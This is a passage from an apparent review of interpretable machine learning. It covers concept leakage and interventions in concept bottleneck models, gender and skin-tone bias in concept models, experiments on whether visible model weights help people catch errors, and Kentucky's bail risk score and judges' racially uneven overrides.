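| Images | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Computer-generated rooms | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
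| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On artificial images, the penalty worked as intended. The models lost some accuracy in exchange for explanations that left nothing out, and they still recognised the concepts about as well as before. The penalty worked less well on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by more than three points and removed almost none of the extra information. The researchers acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult for varied images.

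Milder penalties brought a clearer benefit. On CIFAR-10 and the birds, correcting many concepts could increase the errors of an ordinary CBM. Models with a weak or medium penalty improved more than any of the others when their concepts were corrected. On the animals, where little information had leaked even without the penalty, adding it did not change how much corrections helped.

Galliamov and colleagues take a similar approach and get a more encouraging result. They penalise the total information that the concept values contain about the image, while rewarding information that helps predict the outcome. They measure leakage by how much more information one concept's value carries about the other concepts than the true labels would. On the birds, this score fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for a jointly trained CBM, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. Accuracy on the birds rose for all six types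 of concept model they tried, but on the animals it sometimes fell, by up to about a percentage point.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Almudévar and colleagues withheld useful concepts on purpose, so preventing leakage was bound to lower accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues measured accuracy with the full concept lists, which contain most of the information the task requires. When they removed the most useful half of the bird concepts, the jointly trained model's leakage score rose to 16.3, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.3.

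Even with the penalty, their most accurate bird model leaked more (6.2) than an ordinary CBM did without it. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. In some comparisons, the penalised model's values contained more information about the image than the ordinary CBM's, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. The team suggests that ordinary training also discards useful information, which is possible but hard to confirm from these measurements.

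### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who counts side channels as a form of leakage, accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that eliminating it would make concept models useless for most real tasks. Developers rarely know every relevant concept in advance, and labelling more of them costs money. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the model will be inaccurate unless the missing information reaches the prediction by some other route.

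Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird list to 22 of its 112 concepts and compared two models to show that an accurate, leaky model can still use its concepts properly. One was an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little. The other had a side channel of 500 unnamed values and was trained with an extra penalty for predictions that were wrong after software set every concept to its true value. This penalty makes the model less likely to ignore corrections.

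The side-channel model identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for the CBM. It recognised the 22 concepts almost equally well, with an average AUC of 0.937 against the CBM's 0.939, and its accuracy rose as software corrected more of its concept predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the CBM alone (4.5). Without the extra penalty, the side-channel model shared only two with the CBM.

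This is good evidence that training can keep the named concepts influential, but weaker evidence that people can understand the predictions. Five large weights can match while hundreds of small ones decide the close cases, and the 26 extra points of accuracy came from something other than the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage gives only a partial explanation, and that a partial explanation is worth more when the model is accurate. That is reasonable if the reader knows the explanation is partial, but a patient or doctor who sees only the concept list would not know which predictions depended on the unnamed values.

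Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, or a protected attribute such as gender, because ordinary networks have the same problem, even though people choose concept models partly to avoid it.

Developers can see where an open side channel is, which is an advantage over leakage inside a concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict their side channel during training so that predictions stay close to the concepts, and propose a measure of how much a model relies on the channel. They also use a diagram of which concepts should be relevant to which outcomes to block connections that make no sense.

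### Corrections that do harm along the way

In June, Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage should be benign. The extra values must contain whatever the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. By October, Espinosa Zarlenga had co-written *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that these conditions are not enough. A model can satisfy the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to satisfying the first, and its predictions can still become much worse after a correction.

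This happens because the second step learns from concept values and side-channel values that occur together. Suppose the network often misses red patches on wings in dark photographs, and the second step has learned to compensate whenever the side channel indicates a dark picture. If an expert then adds the red patch, the second step still compensates, so the model counts the patch twice.

The June experiments had concentrated on what happens as software corrects the whole list, but a busy doctor might correct two or three concepts and stop. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and had software correct the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average prediction loss ever rose above its level before the first correction.

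With the penalty from the June paper, the models performed better once all 50 concepts were correct than they had at the start, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state before reaching that point. The team then added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss, and the share fell to 51.4%. Top-1 accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.2% to 78.1%.

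The 91.2% figure counts any increase, however small, so it sounds worse than it is. The worst increase along the way averaged 0.0054 under the June penalty and 0.0004 with the new one. Without either penalty, predictions were worse by 0.0198 on average even after every correction. These averages cover many birds, so they could hide larger harm to individual predictions. The software also never made a mistake about a concept, though a tired doctor might. Concept lists that left more of the task unexplained led to more harm, so a safe model still needs a good list.

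Marcou and colleagues address the same problem by letting the side channel respond to corrections. Their model learns which of the channel's unnamed values tend to vary with which concepts. When someone corrects a concept, the software updates the related values before making a new prediction. Accuracy rose above 90% once all 22 bird concepts were correct, compared with 84.9% for a weighted sum of the true concepts alone.

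The design still depended on training with simulated corrections. Without that training, the accuracy of a model with a 500-value side channel barely changed, however many concepts the software corrected. A user of such a model could correct every concept and still get the same answer.

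## Gender bias in a concept bottleneck model for recognising actions

A network that recognises actions in photographs can use a person's gender as a clue. If most training images labelled "cooking" show women, a woman's face or clothes may make the network more likely to predict "cooking". A concept bottleneck seems to offer a way to prevent this. If the network first predicts concepts such as "a stove" or "a piano" and then predicts the action from those concepts, the final step should never receive the face or the clothes.

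Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested this hope at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used ImSitu, a public collection of photographs labelled with an action and who or what takes part in it. They kept only images that showed one of the 200 most common actions and whose label for the person acting included a gendered word such as "man", "uncle" or "bride". That left 20,792 images, 10,794 of men or boys and 9,998 of women or girls. The totals are almost equal, but within a typical action the more common gender accounts for 61.5% of the images.

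The concept model is label-free and uses concepts from GPT-3. For each action, the team asked GPT-3 for the most important features, things usually seen nearby and a broader category. Software then removed long phrases and phrases too similar to an action or to each other. This left 1,976 concepts, before a final check that each one matched some of the images. Most are objects or places, such as a kettle, a leash or a whiteboard.

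CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored how well each phrase fitted each picture. The concept model predicted the action from a weighted sum of these scores. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary network that used CLIP's unnamed values for each image instead of the concept scores. The team also tested CLIP without further training, by matching each picture directly to the names of the 200 actions.

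### How to measure bias amplification

A model amplifies bias if its answers reveal more about gender than its accuracy can explain. The measure comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, and their own results on ImSitu show how it works:

1. Train a second model, called an attacker, to guess each person's gender from the true action label alone. It was right 68.26% of the time, where chance would give 50%.
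2. Train another attacker on the network's outputs for the same images. It was right 76.93% of the time.
3. Corrupt the true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the network, and train an attacker on those. It was right 56.46% of the time.
4. Subtract the third figure from the second. The bias amplification is 76.93 − 56.46 = 20.47 percentage points.

The third step is necessary because random mistakes make gender harder to infer. If the network's mistakes were unrelated to gender, its answers should reveal no more about gender than the corrupted labels do.

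A model that scores zero could still be unfair, because the measure uses the bias already in the data as its baseline. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) report in *DPA* that 67% of the ImSitu images labelled "cooking" show women, and a model could repeat that association without amplifying it. They also object that the measure does not show the direction of the bias and that the result depends on the attacker's design. But when Wang and colleagues varied the attacker on another dataset, most versions gave results within two points of each other.

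### A small improvement

The ordinary network identified 44.10% of the actions correctly, with a bias amplification of 8.68%. The concept model identified 41.51%, with an amplification of 8.19%, and untrained CLIP identified 30.74%, with an amplification of 7.12%. These amplification figures cannot be compared with the 20.47 from 2018, partly because the earlier attacker used the network's score for every action, while Tong and colleagues describe using only the predicted action.

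Using the concepts therefore reduced the amplification by about 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Even that improvement in amplification is uncertain, because the figures are averages of five runs without margins of error, and a different attacker can change the measure by more than the 0.49-point difference.

Some of the bias was present before the team trained anything. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models trained on a public set of captioned images. They predicted 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias with a simple linear formula based on how often each gender appears in images whose captions mention a given category. Because CLIP scores the concepts, such associations can enter the concept bottleneck model at its first step. For instance, CLIP might rate "a stove" slightly higher when the person standing in the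 kitchen is a woman.

Hiding the person would not have removed every clue to gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) covered each person in a set of everyday photographs with a rectangle, and a network could still tell images of men from images of women with an AUC of 0.708. The average colour of the image alone gave an AUC of 0.58, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. Wang and colleagues found that blacking out faces in ImSitu lowered bias amplification only from 20.47 to 19.78, and that balancing the numbers of men and women for every action left it at 21.63. They suggest that networks rely on unlabelled parts of the image, such as children, who appear more often with women. A concept model passes on a description of the scene, and the scene contains many of the clues to gender.

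### Why the top 25 concepts were not enough

Gender can also influence the concept model's predictions through concept leakage. Tong and colleagues show how this leakage can arise in an image of someone frying food, for which 332 concepts made a non-zero contribution to the prediction. The largest came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", and the model correctly predicted "frying". When the team kept only the 25 largest contributions for each action, the prediction changed to "cooking", with "frying" second.

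A reader who saw only the top of the list would think the stove and the oven explained the answer, although they fit "cooking" just as well. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest, and they decided between the two actions. Shortening a SHAP explanation causes the same problem, but here the full list is exact and only too long to read.

Small contributions can also encode gender. Suppose that 300 concepts each add 0.005 more to "cooking" than to "frying" when the picture shows a woman. None of them would appear in a short list of reasons, but together they add 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "cooking" over "frying" by 4.5. In the frying example, the small contributions are together large enough to change the answer, though this does not prove that they encode gender.

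### Three remedies

If leakage needs many small contributions, using fewer concepts should reduce it. A stronger penalty on the weights did this, but accuracy fell to about 12% when the model used an average of 31 concepts per action. A filter that keeps the *k* highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero worked better, with an accuracy of 37.5% when *k* was 30. When *k* was 1,000, accuracy came close to the ordinary network's, with less bias, but an explanation with 1,000 concepts is too long for a person to read.

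The team also tried removing gendered concepts. It found them by training the concept model to predict gender and looking at the largest weights. For men these included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", and for women "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a receptionist desk". A model can easily do without concepts for clothes, but it may need "a football" to recognise a sport. The men's list also includes "clay", for no obvious reason. The team used a language model's ratings to make another list of 46 concepts to remove.

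Removing concepts and retraining did not reduce bias amplification. Tong and colleagues think the new weights leaked gender through the remaining concepts, much as other inputs can stand in for sex when a developer deletes it from an additive model. Setting the gendered concepts to zero without retraining lowered amplification slightly, by 0.5 points with the 50 concepts from the gender predictor and by 0.3 points with the language model's list, but also lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

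The last remedy was adversarial training, which also narrowed the gap in the digital lender's data. Here the second model is trained to predict gender.

| Model | Gender labels needed to train it | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | Yes | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model | No | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept model, adversarial training | Yes | 40.06% | 6.87% |
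| Concept model with filter | No | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept model with filter, adversarial training | Yes | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias from the first row to the last. Much of this comes from adversarial training, which also works on a black box and cut the ordinary network's bias amplification by 17%. The best evidence that the concepts help comes from the two adversarially trained models with nearly equal accuracy (42.83% and 42.69%), of which the filtered concept model amplified bias by 0.92 points less.

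Adjusting layers before the final one may reduce amplification further. In the 2018 experiments on ImSitu, adversarial training of a whole network cut amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 and lowered a standard measure of accuracy by about two points. The MIT team left CLIP unchanged and adjusted only the final layer, so the scores still contained whatever CLIP had learned about gender.

The filter needs no gender labels, which are often missing or unreliable. Asking a language model to rate the concepts does not need them either, but using a gender predictor to find gendered concepts does. A developer still needs gender labels for some images to check whether the filter worked, because the attacker has to be trained to predict gender.

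The readable weights helped the team see what adversarial training had changed. For "frying", the largest increases were in concepts clearly connected with frying, while "a kitchen timer", which could equally suggest cooking, lost influence. But some large changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, which the team takes as another sign of leakage. The team also used the weights to draw up the list of gendered concepts, which could help a developer decide what kinds of images to collect. Measuring the bias, however, required testing the model's outputs, as in Amsterdam.

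Correcting a concept by hand may not stop a bias either. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented casting decision in which a biased manager counts only attractive applicants as qualified. Fixing the value of "qualified" should have stopped attractiveness from affecting who was hired. But in an ordinary concept model with a weighted sum, the measured effect of attractiveness rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept feeds directly into the decision. The effect fell to zero in the paper's own model, which arranges concepts in a diagram of causes and effects. However, the team built the data so that attractiveness could affect hiring only through "qualified", and nobody has such a diagram for 200 everyday actions.

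### Concepts that are less accurate for some patients

Medical concepts usually come from experts, who should be a more trustworthy source than GPT-3 but can still label a concept less accurately for some groups. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that dermatologists labelled with 48 concepts. One is erythema, or redness, which is harder to see on dark skin.

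Among patients with the same disease, the odds that an image had the erythema label were only 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If 60% of light-skinned patients with a given disease had the label, about 20% of dark-skinned patients with that disease would have it. Labels for darkened and lightened patches were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Raised bumps and scaling, two concepts that do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

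A concept model trained on these labels learned the pattern without receiving the patients' skin type. Its odds ratio for erythema on new images was 0.25. A doctor could correct a wrong "no erythema" in the explanation, but may also miss the redness when working from the same photograph.

Software for finding labelling mistakes did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues looked for images that SkinCon marks as free of erythema (redness) although a dermatologist's caption mentions it. Three detection methods had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, compared with 0.72 for a rule that used only the disease, not the image. Two of the methods flag labels that differ from the model's predictions, so they will not flag these errors if the model has learned to miss redness on dark skin.

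The study does not establish how many of the missing labels are mistakes. Only 109 images were suitable for checking against the captions, too few to confirm that erythema was missing more often on dark skin. Dark patches after inflammation are more common in darker skin, so part of that difference may be genuine. The main analysis also had only 242 images of dark skin.

### Better concepts and who chooses them

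Concept models can resist such shortcuts when the concepts and their detectors are good. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built one from 150 concepts that a language model drew from medical research papers. In the training images, everyone with a positive label belonged to one group and everyone with a negative label to another. The test images reversed this pattern. The table shows accuracy before and after the reversal.

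| Misleading trait | Black box, before | Black box, after | Concept model, before | Concept model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, chest X-rays | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| Race, chest X-rays | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Skin colour, skin lesions | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |

The black box had largely learned to recognise the group, while the concept model had learned more about the disease. However, the concept model's accuracy still fell to 38.8% when age was the misleading trait in chest X-rays. On ordinary skin images without a misleading trait, it was about six percentage points less accurate than the best black box.

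The difference from the ImSitu result probably comes more from how the model recognises concepts than from the medical setting. Yang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each concept, using clinical reports for the X-rays and machine-written captions for the skin images. When they used CLIP's scores instead, overall accuracy fell by about four points on X-rays and five on skin images. An earlier concept model that relied on CLIP's scores reached only 51.3% after the reversal by sex. The confounding in these medical datasets is also more extreme than in ImSitu, where gender and action are only loosely linked, so a large gain on them does not guarantee a large gain on ImSitu.

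Someone still has to decide which concepts belong on the list. Popoola and Sheppard warn that this choice can build in cultural and social assumptions that disadvantage some groups. Asking the model's users to choose may not solve this problem. In *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023), people who chose concepts for 900 bird photographs differed in which ones they preferred to reason with and had trouble picking the most informative.

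When GPT-3 generates the concepts, they depend on what it associates with the name of an action. Some of its concepts were too abstract to see, and Tong and colleagues suggest that "arms embraced" would be better than "love". Medical sources do not guarantee visible concepts either. Two medical students rated samples of the concepts that Yang and colleagues had drawn from research papers. The concepts scored at least 3.7 out of 4 for relevance, but the X-ray concepts scored only 2.77 for whether a person could check them in an image.

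### The limits of two gender labels

The ImSitu labels record how an annotator described the person in a photograph, and that person may describe themselves differently. The team's word lists allow only male and female, so the study cannot show how the model treats people who are neither, or people whose appearance does not match what an annotator expects.

The images have no labels for race or age. Tong and colleagues argue that the filter is likely to reduce other biases, or at least not to worsen them, because it does not target gender in particular. This is plausible but untested. The effect on combinations such as older women or black men is also untested. Bias amplification is also a single figure for the whole dataset, so it does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about women or about men.

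Adding race labels would be harder than adding gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label the perceived race or ethnicity of people in 648 images, and the annotators' agreement was only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An attacker trained on such labels would partly learn the annotators' guesses.

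## Apartment prices and bail: whether people use a model's transparency

The readable weights in the ImSitu experiments helped researchers who had time to study them, but a judge or loan officer often has only a few minutes for a case. The argument for interpretable models assumes that they too will notice when a model they can read is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* and found that seeing how a model works can make it harder to catch a large mistake by the model.

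### Four ways of showing the same prediction

The Microsoft Research team asked people recruited online to estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. It preregistered the experiments, publishing its hypotheses before collecting the data.

Most participants had help from a model that added up weighted inputs. The two-input version's price was a constant plus $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-input version kept those weights and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment.

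For each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so differences between the four groups came from how the team presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

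People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency helped them understand it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

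The group shown all eight weights made the largest errors both in guessing the model's output and in estimating prices. The team had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in the first two experiments.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The model does not account for whether an apartment has a sensible number of bathrooms for its bedrooms, so in a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price. The team invented such an apartment to see who would correct the prediction.

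| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only, with a warning for half the people | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

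The results were similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in the first two experiments. People who had a model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people who had none, and among those with a model, the ones who saw its weights did worse.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook the odd number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the weights correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and may have stayed near it. People with the black box started from a lower guess because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

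The third experiment removed the guess about the model and also measured how far people moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-input model with visible weights and the eight-input black box. It also did not differ significantly between black-box predictions labeled "Model" and those labeled "Human Expert".

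In the fourth experiment, people again did not guess the model's output, but they saw its prediction before making any estimate. Those who saw the weights were still worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on the earlier guess cannot fully explain the effect. Half of the participants also saw a message in red telling them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The message led people to correct the model more, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who did not was no longer significant. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, some of the difference may have remained.

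This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it, because the message named the two facts that mattered and so would have helped people who had missed them for any reason. If overload is the cause, the two weights shown in this experiment were enough to produce it, and even the four-line loan scorecard has more numbers to read.

The team suggests asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them. The third experiment gives some support to asking for an estimate first. Warning people requires software that can recognise an unusual case, and the developer may not know in advance which combinations of features will mislead the model.

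### Explainability as people judge it

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable and black-box models on public-policy tasks, measuring their accuracy and how explainable people found them. The study found no direct trade-off between the two, which supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate. But people did not find the interpretable models more explainable, which weakens the argument for recommending them on the grounds that people will understand them better.

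The result does not affect the argument from faithfulness, since people can find a false explanation clear. Studies of explainability therefore need to test both whether people feel they understand and whether their understanding is correct.

Discrimination is harder to notice than an unusual apartment, because a group's higher error rate is not visible in any single case. Participants in the apartment experiments were not asked to look for discrimination.

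### Kentucky's twelve questions

American judges set bail, the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial, and often require money. Kentucky has scored defendants to help with this decision since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives the points table that the state used from March 2011 to June 2013 to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

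| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Wanted for missing court, or missed it before in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
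| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court before over a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

The score was as simple as any scorecard, with totals of 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An official called the judge, described the case and could give the risk level, but not the points. A defendant whose only problem was a pending case had 7 points, as did one with no verified address, no means of support, an earlier misdemeanour and a history of drug abuse. The judge, who made the decision, would hear "moderate" for both and so did not benefit from the score's simplicity.

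On 8 June 2011, House Bill 463 made release without money bail the recommended default in low and moderate risk cases, which made up 90% of the total. Judges, who had been free to ignore the risk level, now had to consider it. They could still override the default by giving the official on the phone a reason as short as "flight risk".

### How often judges overrode the default

Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform in 2018, comparing trends before and after the law. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the default, but they rose by four. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016.

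The law ran to 150 pages and also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily isolate the effect of the default. Albright excluded the offences affected by that change and studied about 131,000 first bail decisions. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, were the comparison group. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this by about 15 points, while the rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges still overrode the default in more than half of these low- and moderate-risk cases.

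Many of the defendants spared money bail could probably have paid it, which would help explain why bail changed much more than releases did.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But they had already been 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid it before the law, partly because they were labelled "moderate" rather than "high". The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the default on borderline cases.

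That estimate could be too high if some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. Albright checked this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Adjusting for the other 20% or so leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

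The points table stayed the same throughout, so a better or clearer score does not explain why judges became more lenient. Albright argues that a default protects them. If someone they release commits a crime, an elected judge can say that the legislature recommended release. The data fit this explanation but do not record judges' motives, and some judges may simply have treated the recommendation as an instruction.

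### The same score and different bail

An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared the effect of the default by race. The 2025 version omits this analysis. The last column below adds the effect to the earlier rate.

| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | No money bail before the law | Effect of the default | Implied rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
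| White | 31.2% | +17.5 points | 48.7% |
| Black | 29.8% | +9.4 points | 39.2% |

Judges thus overrode the default for about 51% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical scores. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants across all risk levels would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

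One possible reason is that judges interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Stevenson told the reporter that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

Albright's analysis suggests that the racial difference came mainly from differences between judges. When the calculation allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. For every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants among a judge's cases, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points smaller. Stevenson had found a similar pattern between courts. The cause is unclear, because the link with race was no longer significant once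 Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. The remaining quarter of the difference could also reflect some unequal treatment by individual judges.

Either way, two defendants with equal scores had unequal chances of avoiding money bail. Reading the twelve questions would not have revealed this, because the inequality arose after the official had added up the points.

Judges can depart from a score. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions, reports that pretrial officers can override it too.

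### Readers with more time and training

An advocate of interpretable models could reply that these results don't apply to the readers who matter most. The apartment experiments paid members of the public between $1.00 and $2.50 for a short task with nothing at stake, whereas an auditor might spend weeks on one model. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) make the related criticism that most explanation methods have no clear use or intended reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ with experts or with other kinds of model, such as rule lists.

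The researchers' own work is good evidence for the reply. To design the test apartments, they looked at the model's weights, saw that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom if nothing else changed, and worked out which apartments the model would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule used transparency in the same way. Both groups were looking for faults in the model rather than deciding a case.

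The reply is weaker for judges. They are experienced professionals, but a Kentucky bail decision takes only a few minutes, so a brief task is fairly similar to their work. The Kentucky studies do not show how judges would use a fully visible score, however, because neither Stevenson nor Albright could compare judges who saw the points with judges who heard only the level.

Auditors also need more than the model. An auditor who read Kentucky's table could object to adding two points for lacking a settled address, which counts against people with insecure housing. But the same auditor would have needed the judges' decisions to find the racial gap in bail, just as the reporters in Amsterdam needed counts of wrong flags.
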